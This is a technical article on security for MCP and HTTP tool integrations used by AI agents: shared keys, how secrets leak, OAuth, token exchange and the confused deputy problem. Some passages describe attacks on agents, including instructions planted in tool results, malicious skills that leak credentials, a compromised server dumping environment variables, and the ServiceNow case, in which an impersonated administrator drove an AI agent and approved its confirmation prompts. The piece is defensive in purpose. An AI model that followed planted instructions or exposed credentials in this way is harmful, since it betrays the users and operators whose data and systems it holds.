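# Security of MCP and HTTP tool integrations for AI agents: shared keys, data egress and limits on damage

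## How an agent calls a backend service

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot look up an order or correct a web page. Developers give the model tools, which are functions that do things such as search a database or send a message, and let it choose which one to use. Most tools call a backend, the service or database that carries out the request. The backend commonly authorizes a call by checking a key sent with it, and often every caller sends the same key.

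How much harm such a system can do depends on what the key permits and who can influence the model's choices. Both depend on which program sends the call, what the call contains and whose credential it carries.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and read what they return. One round goes like this:

1. Software around the model assembles the context: the developer's instructions, the user's question, descriptions of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model reads all of it as one long text.
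2. The model produces output. When that output is a tool call, it consists of a tool's name and some arguments, such as `get_customer` and a customer number.
3. Software outside the model reads the name and arguments and makes the actual call.
4. Whatever comes back, known as the tool result, goes onto the end of the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer text. It produces either another tool call or a final answer, which ends the loop.

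The model never opens a network connection, so the surrounding software can keep passwords and keys hidden from it, and ordinary code can refuse a call at step 3. Step 4 is riskier because the result is added to the same text as the user's question, and the model also reads any instructions somebody has planted in that result.

In a hypothetical online shop, support staff use an assistant of this kind with four tools. `search_tickets` searches customer messages, and `get_customer` returns one customer's record. `fetch_page` retrieves a web page, such as a courier's notice about delays. `update_article` edits the shop's public help pages. One backend stores the tickets, the help articles and 50,000 customer records. A single key gives full access to this backend, so anyone who sends it can read, change or delete anything there. Every tool except `fetch_page` needs the key, because `fetch_page`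 contacts the web instead of the backend.

### MCP: hosts, clients and servers

The shop's developers could connect each tool to the assistant by hand. Across an industry, though, connecting five assistants to twenty services this way would take a hundred separate connections. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says the company did this because every new data source needed its own custom connector. With MCP, each assistant and service adds support for the protocol once, which ideally reduces the hundred connections to twenty-five pieces of work. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade press, gives the general form of this calculation and reports that Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025.

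MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, here the support assistant. It runs the loop, holds the conversation, and contains one or more clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools. It may be a small process on somebody's laptop, and it usually sits in front of the backend, which is a server in the everyday sense.

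The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it a design principle that the host keeps the full conversation and sends a server only what it needs. This principle governs what the host sends by default, but the server still receives any part of the conversation that the model copies into a tool's arguments.

A client sends a server a `tools/list` request to find out which tools it offers. The response gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool takes. The host can then put these listings into the model's context, where the model uses them to choose which tool to call. The server's author therefore writes part of the text that steers the model.

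*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes tools as "model-controlled" and says there should always be a person able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement, so an agent that calls tools with nobody watching can still conform. The same document recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. An agent often follows a failed call with a slightly different one.

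### Local and remote servers

A client and server can communicate in two standard ways. In the first, called stdio (for "standard input and output"), the client starts the server as a process on the same machine. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) has the two programs write messages to each other one line at a time, over channels that the operating system provides, without a network. A stdio server gets its credentials from its environment, which is the group of settings the machine passes to the process when it starts.

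The second way is HTTP, the protocol of the web. The server runs as a network service, perhaps in another company's data center, and typically serves many clients.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, put the stdio server inside the same trust boundary as the host and the HTTP server outside it, where it needs the same protections as any web application. This correctly describes who can reach the server, but it doesn't mean the server's code is safe. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, points out that a local server runs under the user's identity and can reach the user's files, and that people mostly install such servers from public package collections. A local server can also call a remote backend with a key from its environment, so "local" describes only the connection between the host and the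 server.

MCP was originally designed for a single application communicating with a process on the same machine (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). According to Zhou and colleagues, the first version of the specification, from 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. The protocol has since become much more web-oriented, and its largest revision, dated July 28, 2026, changed the form of the request.

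### What a request looks like

Suppose the model has chosen `get_customer` and customer number 20417. Under the July 2026 revision the assistant's client would send something close to this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: support-tools
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_customer
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Authorization: Bearer FIRST-HOP-TOKEN
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json

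{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_customer",
    "arguments": { "customer_id": "20417" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "support-assistant",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
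  }
}
```

The HTTP headers come before the blank line, and the body comes after it. The body is in JSON-RPC, a convention for writing a function call as structured text. The model supplied only the tool's name and the customer number, and software added the rest.

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `Authorization` | The credential for this request. "Bearer" means that it works for anyone who holds it. |
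| `Accept` | The client can take a single answer or a stream of events. |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The revision in use; it must match the copy in `_meta`. |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Copies of the method and the tool's name, for equipment that routes traffic without opening the body. |
| `arguments` | The values that the model chose. |
| `clientInfo` | The name that the client gives itself. |
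| `clientCapabilities` | Optional features that the client supports. The field is compulsory even when empty. |

The client fills in `clientInfo` to identify itself, but the protocol does not verify it, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against relying on it for security decisions. Only the `Authorization` line affects who may call. The specification's sample request omits that line and also the `Accept` line, which clients must send. Arcade, a vendor with a checklist for client developers, shows both lines.

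The two `Mcp-` headers are new in this revision and create a risk. Many companies put a gateway in front of their servers to inspect traffic and block some of it. A gateway that checks only the headers could allow a request with `search_tickets` in the header even though the body calls `update_article`. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers and reject the request if they differ. Servers on older revisions do not make this comparison, so a gateway that filters by header should also check the version and reject requests that use an older one.

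Until July 2026, a client first sent an `initialize` message, and the server could answer with a session number that the client repeated on every later request, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers showed in their preview of the revision. This tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued the number, or forced all the copies to share a store of sessions. Operators of large services disliked both. The new protocol is stateless, meaning each request contains everything the server needs to process it, so any copy can answer.

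The main security effect of the change is that a server may no longer accept a request just because it accepted an earlier one on the same connection. Each request must carry its own credential, and the server must check it. An application that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier for it, which the model sends back as an ordinary argument. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a server that authenticates its callers should not treat this identifier as proof of permission, and should check on every call whether the caller may use that basket.

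Field names and headers may well change again. The protocol's lead maintainers announced a schedule of two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

### Two hops, two credentials

The request above reaches only the MCP server, which holds no customer records, so the server has to send its own request to the backend. A tool call over MCP therefore makes two hops, each with its own credential. The assistant presents a token that the MCP server accepts, and the server then presents the backend's key to the backend. According to a summary by the gateway vendor Zuplo, MCP's authorization rules forbid the server from passing along the assistant's token instead of using its own credential.

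Authentication checks that a caller is who or what it claims to be, and authorization determines what that caller may do. A trust boundary is a point where a system receives requests or data from a party it does not control, and so should check them. The attack surface is all the places where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out of it. Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should hold only the rights that the task requires.

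A system can do well on one hop and badly on the other. Zhou and colleagues measured the first hop by searching the public internet for remote MCP servers, and confirmed 7,973 that were live. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29% asked for a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard by which a user grants an application limited access to an account. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company's customer-management system and was meant for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 internal records, with customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The MCP server already had access to the database behind it, so any protection on the database did not stop strangers from getting records through the server.

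These percentages describe servers that a search engine for internet-connected devices can find, so they leave out servers on private company networks. Even the number of public servers is uncertain. Padilla cites a count of over 21,000 public endpoints in May 2026, but could confirm only 640 production servers in his own scans that July. Around four in ten of the servers in one scan were gone three days later.

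Many agents call an ordinary HTTP interface without MCP, using a few lines of code in the host. Many MCP servers are themselves a thin layer over such an interface. For example, Clubic's *Le MCP, c'est quoi ?* describes a server that uses a calendar's existing interface to find and create meetings. Without MCP, the two hops become one and the host holds the backend's key. Somebody still has to decide what the key allows, and the backend's answer still ends up in the model's context.

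### One question from start to finish

A customer writes to the shop that she has moved, and a support employee asks the assistant for the address on file for customer 20417. The host puts the question into the model's context alongside the four tool descriptions. The model outputs a call to `get_customer` with that number. The client wraps the call in the request shown earlier, adds its token and sends it over the first hop.

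The MCP server checks the token, which shows that the call comes from the support assistant but not which employee asked. It compares headers with body and confirms that the customer number has the right format. Then it writes a new request for the second hop:

```http
GET /customers/20417 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop-backend
X-API-Key: THE-ONE-SHARED-KEY
```

The backend checks that the key matches its stored value and returns the record. These three lines contain no information about the employee, the question or the language model's role in choosing the number. The MCP server packs the record into a tool result, the client passes it to the host, and the host appends the whole record to the context, including the phone number and past orders as well as the address. The model runs once more and writes a one-line reply with the street and postcode.

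Every program worked as intended, and the employee got a correct answer. The task only required reading one record, but the key used to fetch it also allowed deleting all 50,000 records.

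## Shared secrets: what a key proves and how keys leak

The shop's backend accepts any request whose `X-API-Key` header matches the value it has on file. This is shared-secret authentication, in which the caller and the service hold the same value and the service treats anyone who presents it as authorized to call. API keys and database passwords work this way, as do the personal access tokens that sites such as GitHub let users create for their own scripts.

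A matching key shows only that the request came from a person or program that has a copy of the key. Suppose the shop's newsletter program and nightly backup use the same key as the MCP server, and a developer once pasted it into a script on a laptop. At least four holders then have the same rights on the backend, and its log doesn't show which one sent a request. The log doesn't show how many holders there are either, because copying a key leaves no trace at the service that accepts it.

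The match also doesn't depend on the rest of the request. Someone who captures the request for customer 20417 can send it again next week, or change the number to 20418, and the key will still match. TLS, the encryption behind `https`, prevents both while the request is traveling, but its protection ends wherever a program decrypts the traffic. A gateway that inspects requests can read the key, and a log that records headers keeps a copy of it.

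### The ServiceNow case

In October 2025, a flaw became known in ServiceNow, a platform that large organizations use for IT support and staff requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from outside programs such as Slack. Each program presents a static secret to show that it is an approved integration. The platform then has to link the person chatting to a ServiceNow account, so that the chatbot acts with that person's rights.

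Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that both steps were weak in the integrations that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. ServiceNow had shipped them with a secret that was the same for every customer and never changed. The secret alone gave no special rights, but the linking step required only the secret and an email address, with no password or second factor. An outsider who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator.

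Costello could send messages in someone else's name, but the replies went to a fixed address outside his control, so the effect looked small at first. Then he found that the same interface could start ServiceNow's AI agents. One example agent, which ServiceNow installed for every customer, could create records in any table of the database. Impersonating an administrator, Costello had the agent create a user account and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

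The agent stopped for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see the question, so he waited up to ten seconds and then sent an approval through the same channel. The platform accepted it because it identified him as the administrator.

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, and a week later ServiceNow had replaced the secrets and removed the example agent. Customers who ran their own copies had to install the fixed versions themselves. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, includes ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and a January 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) also reported no known attacks.

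A different secret for each customer would have limited a leak to one customer. It wouldn't have fixed the linking step, because anyone with that customer's secret could still have chosen any identity. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor at that step. The shop would make the same mistake if its MCP server put the employee's email address in a header and the backend accepted the address because the key was correct.

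### Signed requests, short-lived tokens and private keys

A caller can prove that it holds a key without sending it. It computes a code from the key and the request, and sends the code instead. The usual function for this is HMAC, a keyed hash:

```text
message   = method + "\n" + path + "\n" + timestamp + "\n" + SHA-256(body)
signature = HMAC(key, message)

HMAC(key, message) = H((key XOR opad) + H((key XOR ipad) + message))
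```

Here `+` joins strings, and `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. `ipad` and `opad` are fixed constants, and the caller first pads the key to the length that `H` works on. For the address lookup, the method is `GET`, the path is `/customers/20417` and the body is empty. The backend computes the signature with its own copy of the key and compares it with the caller's. The two signatures differ if anyone has changed the customer number.

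The backend also rejects timestamps older than, say, five minutes, so a captured request soon stops working. To block a replay within those five minutes, the caller can add a random number to the message, and the backend accepts each number only once. The signature protects only what is in the message, so if a path carries search terms after a question mark, the caller has to sign those too.

HMAC still relies on a shared secret, because the backend needs the same key to check the signature. With plain API keys, the backend can store only hashes, but with HMAC it needs the key itself or something that can sign in its place, so anyone who reads its store can sign as any caller. The backend also still can't distinguish between two callers that use the same key. Signing keeps the key out of gateways and logs, which receive only a signature that soon expires, but it doesn't protect a key stored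 in a configuration file.

A short-lived token is a bearer credential that expires, for example after 15 minutes. An authorization server issues each new token when the caller presents a longer-lived credential, such as a refresh token or the caller's own secret. The caller never sends that longer-lived credential to the backend, so the backend's logs can't leak it, but a thief who finds it on the caller's machine can keep getting new tokens.

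The last option uses a private key that the service never holds. In mutual TLS, the caller and the service both present certificates while they open the encrypted connection, and the caller signs part of that exchange with its certificate's private key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an internet standard from 2023, does something similar with a short signed statement in the HTTP headers of each request. The statement contains the method, the address, the time, a one-time identifier and a hash of the caller's access token. The token contains a fingerprint of the caller's public key, so the service can check that the token belongs to the key that signed the statement. Somebody who steals only the token can't use it. The statement doesn't cover the request body or the query parameters in the address, so the service still relies on TLS to protect those.

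| Credential | What a copied request gives a thief | What a copy of the service's store gives a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Static key | The key, until somebody revokes it | The key, unless the service stores only a hash |
| HMAC signature | At most a repeat of that request, for a few minutes | The power to sign as any caller |
| Short-lived token | Anything the token allows, until it expires | Nothing, if the service checks tokens with the issuer's public key |
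| Token bound to a private key | With mutual TLS, nothing usable. With DPoP, if the service accepts used identifiers, more requests with the same method and address for a short time, with any body or search terms | Nothing that can sign a request |

A private key in an ordinary file can leak like any other file. Special hardware can prevent the key from being exported, but malware on the machine can still use the hardware to sign requests. Each of these credentials identifies a program, so the backend can't determine which employee made a request unless each employee has a separate credential.

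### Where keys leak

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, lists token mismanagement and secret exposure first in its top ten for MCP, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). The entry covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets that remain in a model's memory or in protocol logs.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a frequently cited report from the security vendor Astrix, reported that 88% of open-source MCP servers need credentials. It put the share of servers using static API keys or personal access tokens at 53%, and the share using OAuth at 8.5%. Of the API keys, 79% reach the server through environment variables.

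Astrix got these numbers by collecting 5,205 GitHub repositories and having a language model read each one's README, or introductory page, but not its code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the "over 5,200" servers in the announcement are probably closer to 3,600. Astrix also benefits from an alarming result, since it released a free tool for the problem along with the study and sells a larger product. The language model put 26.4% of servers in an "unknown" category even though their READMEs mentioned credentials, but static credentials would still lead OAuth by 53% to 35% if all of those servers used OAuth.

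The Astrix figures mostly concern the second hop, from MCP server to backend. For the first hop, Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of live remote servers ask for a static token or key.

**Configuration files.** GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 24,008 different secrets leaked in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked secrets, verified that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. The number that worked is probably higher, because many kinds of credential can't be tested automatically. GitGuardian partly blames official quick-start guides for popular servers, which show the key written into the configuration file that developers then upload with their code.

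A file kept on the laptop can also be exposed. In tests described in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, the security firm Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, kept its configuration on macOS in a file that any user or process could read. Malware can look for such files at predictable locations, and backup software may copy them to the cloud. The firm recommends the credential stores built into Windows and macOS, which encrypt their contents.

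**Environment variables and command lines.** An environment variable keeps the key out of the repository, but any code running in the process can read it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of MCP threats, describes a compromised server that gets a tool to print every environment variable and then sends the keys to an attacker. According to the documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the agent can print, send or save any value its administrators make available through environment variables. Command lines are often worse, because many systems let one program list the arguments of another. GitGuardian found setup guides that put keys in command-line arguments.

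**Source code.** *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found working keys for language models in the published code of MCP servers. One was a Google Gemini key in a server that edits Excel files, and anyone who copied the key could run up charges on the owner's account. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) automatically analyzed 10,655 servers and also found exposed bearer tokens, API keys and plaintext credentials.

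Deleting a key from the code doesn't undo the leak, since other people may have copied the repository. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that they alerted developers to hard-coded credentials in 107 repositories. After the developers removed them, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

**The model's context and chat logs.** Chen and colleagues studied agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. They sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and ran 3,156 suspicious ones in isolated containers with fake credentials. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, and 83 of those were deliberately malicious.

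In the other 437, which leaked through carelessness, 73.5% of the problems involved printed or logged output. A developer prints a token to check that a login works and forgets to delete the line. In ordinary software the token ends up on a screen or in a log, but agent frameworks add a script's output to the model's context, where anyone who can question the agent can ask for the token.

Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. But by their own classification, 237 skills leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs and otherwise leaked only when they processed a web page or file with planted instructions. The share that leaks reliably without an attacker is therefore smaller than 466 of 520.

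An MCP server can make the same mistake in an error message. If `get_customer` fails and the server returns the complete request to help with debugging, the `X-API-Key` line goes into the context along with the error. Some coding agents let developers list files that the agent shouldn't open. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* points out that this doesn't help once the developer's own code has put a key into a prompt or a tool description.

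Users also type keys into the chat so that the model can pass them to a server. Trail of Bits found that Cursor and Windsurf, two AI code editors, saved whole conversations in log files that any user of the machine could read.

### How long a stolen key works

A stolen credential works until the service stops accepting it. Suppose somebody copies the shop's static key and the shop notices 30 days later. Even if the shop revokes the key immediately, the thief has had 30 days to use it. A stolen 15-minute token works for at most 15 minutes, but a thief who also took the means of renewing it can keep getting new tokens for the same 30 days.

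However, a thief who can make 56 requests a second can copy all 50,000 customer records before a 15-minute token expires. If the backend allows only one request a second, the thief can copy 900 records in that time. With a static key, the thief could still copy everything at that rate in about 14 hours, so the shop needs both a short token lifetime and a rate limit.

The 720 hours also depend on the shop acting on the discovery. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found on public GitHub and confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked. The figure shows how often owners leave a leaked key in place, but it's a poor measure of danger because some of these secrets presumably belong to abandoned projects with nothing worth stealing. GitGuardian says owners leave keys in place because copies accumulate in build systems and other teams' settings, and replacing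 a key may break something nobody remembered.

Rotation is the practice of replacing keys, on a schedule or after a leak. A service can rotate without an outage if it accepts two keys for a while:

1. An administrator creates a second key, and the backend starts accepting both.
2. Each caller switches to the new key.
3. The backend logs an identifier for the key behind each request (never the key itself), and the administrator waits until the old identifier stops appearing.
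4. The administrator revokes the old key.

Rotation also limits how long a thief can use a key when nobody notices the theft. If the shop rotates every 30 days, a thief who takes the key at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average, plus the overlap. After a known theft, the shop should revoke the old key at once, because an overlap would leave the thief with a working key. The shop has to accept that some programs will fail until they have the new one.

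Rotation is much easier when each caller has its own key. If all the programs share one key, the shop can't finish step 3 until the newsletter program, the backup and the forgotten script have all switched. With separate keys, it can replace the assistant's key without touching the backup. It can also see in the log which program made a call, and it can let a maintenance program delete customers without giving the assistant the same permission. However, the shop has more keys to store and keep track of.

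### Keeping the key away from the agent

Developers can also keep the key where the agent can't read it. The shop's MCP server already does this, since the model only calls `get_customer` and the server adds the key. An agent that writes and runs its own code needs more separation, because that code can read whatever is in its environment.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one way to keep real credentials out of an agent's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The sandbox holds only a placeholder. A proxy on the host machine intercepts each outgoing request, and if the request matches a service the developer has configured, the proxy looks up the real credential and writes it into the authorization header.

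*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts a proxy in a separate container next to each agent. The proxy holds every key, so the agent's container has none to leak. An earlier audit had found keys in startup scripts, settings files that any user could read, and project folders.

Kenney and colleagues, who work for the vendor Corvic, tested their company's version of this idea. Code they ran inside the sandbox searched environment variables and common file locations for credentials, and sent requests to outside services that echo back whatever they receive. A request to GitHub succeeded without the code holding a key, and no credential appeared anywhere else. All 16 checks gave the expected security result. Separately, a connection to an economic data service failed because the proxy sent the key in a header and the service required it in the URL.

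Sixteen checks by a vendor on its own product show that the mechanism can work, but they didn't cover cases such as redirects or a compromised destination. The vendor's assessment of the remaining risk is more useful. On a scale where 25 is worst, its team lowered the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive rights only from 20 to 15, because a proxy doesn't change what the key permits. These scores are judgments rather than measurements, but the reasoning holds for the shop. If planted text leads the assistant to look up all 50,000 customers, the MCP server will add a valid key to every request.

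Hiding the key still limits what an attacker can do. An attacker who controls the agent can use the key only through the proxy and loses access when the shop shuts the agent down, whereas a copied key works from anywhere until someone revokes it. The proxy can also enforce limits. The one in *Caging the Agents* restricts destinations, request rates and the size of what the agent sends. The shop's server could allow lookups of a single customer and refuse deletions, even though its key permits both.

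A stricter design gives the agent a weaker credential of its own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain. The virtual machine gets a session token with reduced rights, which can be revoked without affecting the user's credentials. A proxy rejects requests to Anthropic's API that use any other key, because an attacker could otherwise use their own key to send data out through an allowed service.

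Astrix's free tool does less. When the MCP server starts, the tool fetches the key from a vault (an encrypted store for secrets) and puts it into an environment variable. This keeps the key out of the configuration file, but code running in the server can still read it. Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't narrow a key's rights or shorten its life.

### When a static key is good enough

Static keys are reasonable when one person runs one server for their own data. The key identifies that person well enough, because nobody else should have it, and there's no login flow to build or authorization server to maintain. Zhou and colleagues found static keys mainly where a server has a single user or where an administrator sets up each connection by hand. Sometimes there is no choice, because many services that people want to connect to an agent don't support OAuth, as Trail of Bits notes.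 Static keys are also less risky for internal systems, since a stolen key is of little use to someone who can't reach the company's network.

This case depends on the key staying where its owner put it. GitGuardian found at least one hard-coded secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It doesn't say how it chose the internal ones, and companies that hire a secret-scanning firm may not be typical. Still, a gap that large suggests people are less careful in places they consider private. GitGuardian also found that 28% of leaks happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where colleagues paste keys to fix a problem quickly.

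Personal machines aren't much safer. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious software packages searched the computers that installed them for secrets. GitGuardian analyzed the results from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Of these machines, 59% were automated build servers rather than personal computers, which weakens the assumption that a key on a machine belongs to one person.

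Network location is a weaker defense for an agent than for ordinary software. An outsider who can't reach the backend may still influence an agent that can, for instance through a customer message that `search_tickets` returns. According to Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, a thief with a stolen MCP configuration needs little technical knowledge, because they can get the data by asking an agent an ordinary question. Trend Micro sells security products, and it presents this as a prediction, not an attack it has observed.

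A static key is therefore defensible for a hobbyist's calendar assistant if the key is stored in the operating system's credential store, permits only what the assistant needs and is easy to revoke. It is also defensible for an internal program with its own narrow key and a rotation schedule that somebody follows. The shop's key meets none of these conditions. Several programs share it, it exposes the data of 50,000 other people, and anyone who finds it can delete everything.

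## Whose permission a tool call uses

Suppose the shop's Belgian support team is allowed to open only the records of Belgian customers. A member of that team asks the assistant for the record of customer 20417, who lives in France. The assistant calls `get_customer`, the MCP server adds the shop's key, and the backend returns the record. The employee wasn't allowed to see it, but the backend could check only the key, which permits reading every record.

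The MCP server used its own rights on behalf of someone who lacked them, a problem known as the confused deputy. Storing the key more securely wouldn't help, because nobody has stolen it.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. So that the compiler could record usage statistics, Tymshare let it write to any file in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

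The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare added the new permission. Hardy argues that checking the file name wouldn't have been a good fix, because customers had legitimate reasons to write to other directories and somebody would have had to update the check for every new sensitive file. In his analysis, the compiler had authority both from the customer who ran it and from its own permission, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

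Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives the right to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

In the shop, the customer number is like the file name because it identifies a record but gives no right to read it. The shop's key is like the compiler's permission. The shop is worse off than Tymshare, whose compiler also had the authority of the customer running it. The shop's MCP server can't use the employee's authority because the token it receives identifies only the assistant.

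A server that does ask users for permission can still run one user's call with another user's rights. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) describes MCP servers that obtain authorization once, keep the resulting credentials, and reuse them for later calls without checking who is calling. If a manager logs in to such a server, a trainee's next call may run with the manager's rights. Huang and colleagues attribute this to servers receiving the caller's identity indirectly, through a model, instead of in an explicit field. An HTTP server can avoid the problem by reading the caller's identity from a token on each request, provided the token identifies a person.

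### Delegated access, step by step

OAuth can supply such a token, and the employee never has to give the assistant her password. An authorization server, which may be the company's existing login system, handles the login and issues the token. In the flow that the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines, the shop's assistant would go through these steps:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server answers with status 401 ("unauthorized") and the address of a metadata document. It should also name the scope, meaning the permission that the call needs, such as `customers:read`.
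2. The client reads the document to find the authorization server, fetches that server's own metadata, and records its identifier, called the issuer.
3. The client gets or looks up a client ID, which tells the authorization server which application is asking.
4. The client generates a random string, the verifier, and keeps it. It then opens the employee's browser at the authorization server, with a hash of the verifier, the scope, and the address of the MCP server it wants to call.
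5. The employee logs in, sees what the assistant is asking for, and approves.
6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client's return address with a one-time code.
7. The client sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server and receives an access token.
8. The client includes the token in every request to the MCP server.

The verifier is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client computes the hash in step 4 like this:

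```text
challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))
```

The code in step 6 passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. That program can't use the code without the verifier, which it can't compute from the challenge. In step 7 the authorization server hashes the verifier and checks that the hash matches the earlier challenge. Desktop applications depend on this protection because everyone who installs one would get a copy of any password built into it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a client to refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list PKCE support.

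The token may be a signed document with contents like these, although real tokens normally use full web addresses for the issuer and audience:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "employee-311",
  "client_id": "support-assistant",
  "aud": "support-tools",
  "scope": "customers:read",
  "exp": 1791388800
}
```

Here `sub` is the person who gave access, `client_id` is the application that received it, and `aud` is the audience, the only service that should accept the token. The MCP server checks the token's signature, expiry time (`exp`), audience and scope. It returns 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and 403 if the token is valid but lacks the required scope.

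The scope `customers:read` covers a type of action, not particular records, so on its own it would let employee 311 read all 50,000. The shop still has to write the code that enforces the Belgian team's limit. That code takes the employee's identity from `sub`, which is reliable because of OAuth, and compares her team with the customer's country.

Scopes also tend to accumulate. If the employee later asks the assistant to correct a help article, the server returns a 403 error that names the missing scope, and the client requests a new token. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends requesting the earlier scopes along with the new one, so that the client doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. After one correction in the morning, the assistant may still be able to edit articles all afternoon. A refresh token can extend that access, even after the employee has left her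 desk. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects agents to make long-running access more common, since they can keep working long after the user's last instruction.

### A separate token for the backend

Employee 311's token has the MCP server as its audience, and the server still has to call the backend. MCP forbids forwarding the token to the backend, known as token passthrough, although that would be the easiest method.

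If the backend accepted tokens issued for the MCP server, the assistant could send its token straight to the backend and bypass the server's rate limits and argument checks. Somebody who stole a token from one service could use it at every other service that accepted it. The backend's log could also show the wrong program as the source of a request, which would make incidents harder to investigate. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives these reasons against sharing tokens and adds that a server that only relays requests today may later need its own controls, which are easier to add if its tokens were separate from the start.

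The server must therefore present a different credential. When the backend belongs to another company, the server can act as an OAuth client and send the employee through a second login and consent. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a server for the note-taking service Notion issues one token to the assistant and obtains another from Notion.

When the shop runs both services, token exchange can avoid the second login. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines a request in which the MCP server trades the employee's token for one that the backend accepts:

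```text
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = (employee 311's token for support-tools)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
audience           = shop-backend
scope              = customers:read
```

The authorization server decides whether to allow the exchange. The new token can keep `employee-311` as `sub`, name `shop-backend` as its audience, and identify the MCP server in the `act` field as the party acting for the employee. The backend can then apply the employee's rights and log both names. Forwarding the original token would also identify the employee, but the exchanged token works only at the backend, and the authorization server can give it fewer rights.

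Token exchange is more like Tymshare's system call than Hardy's capability, because the new token carries the employee's authority but the customer number still arrives separately as a plain value. If the MCP server also keeps the shop's key for other jobs, a bug that makes it use that key instead of the token brings back the original problem.

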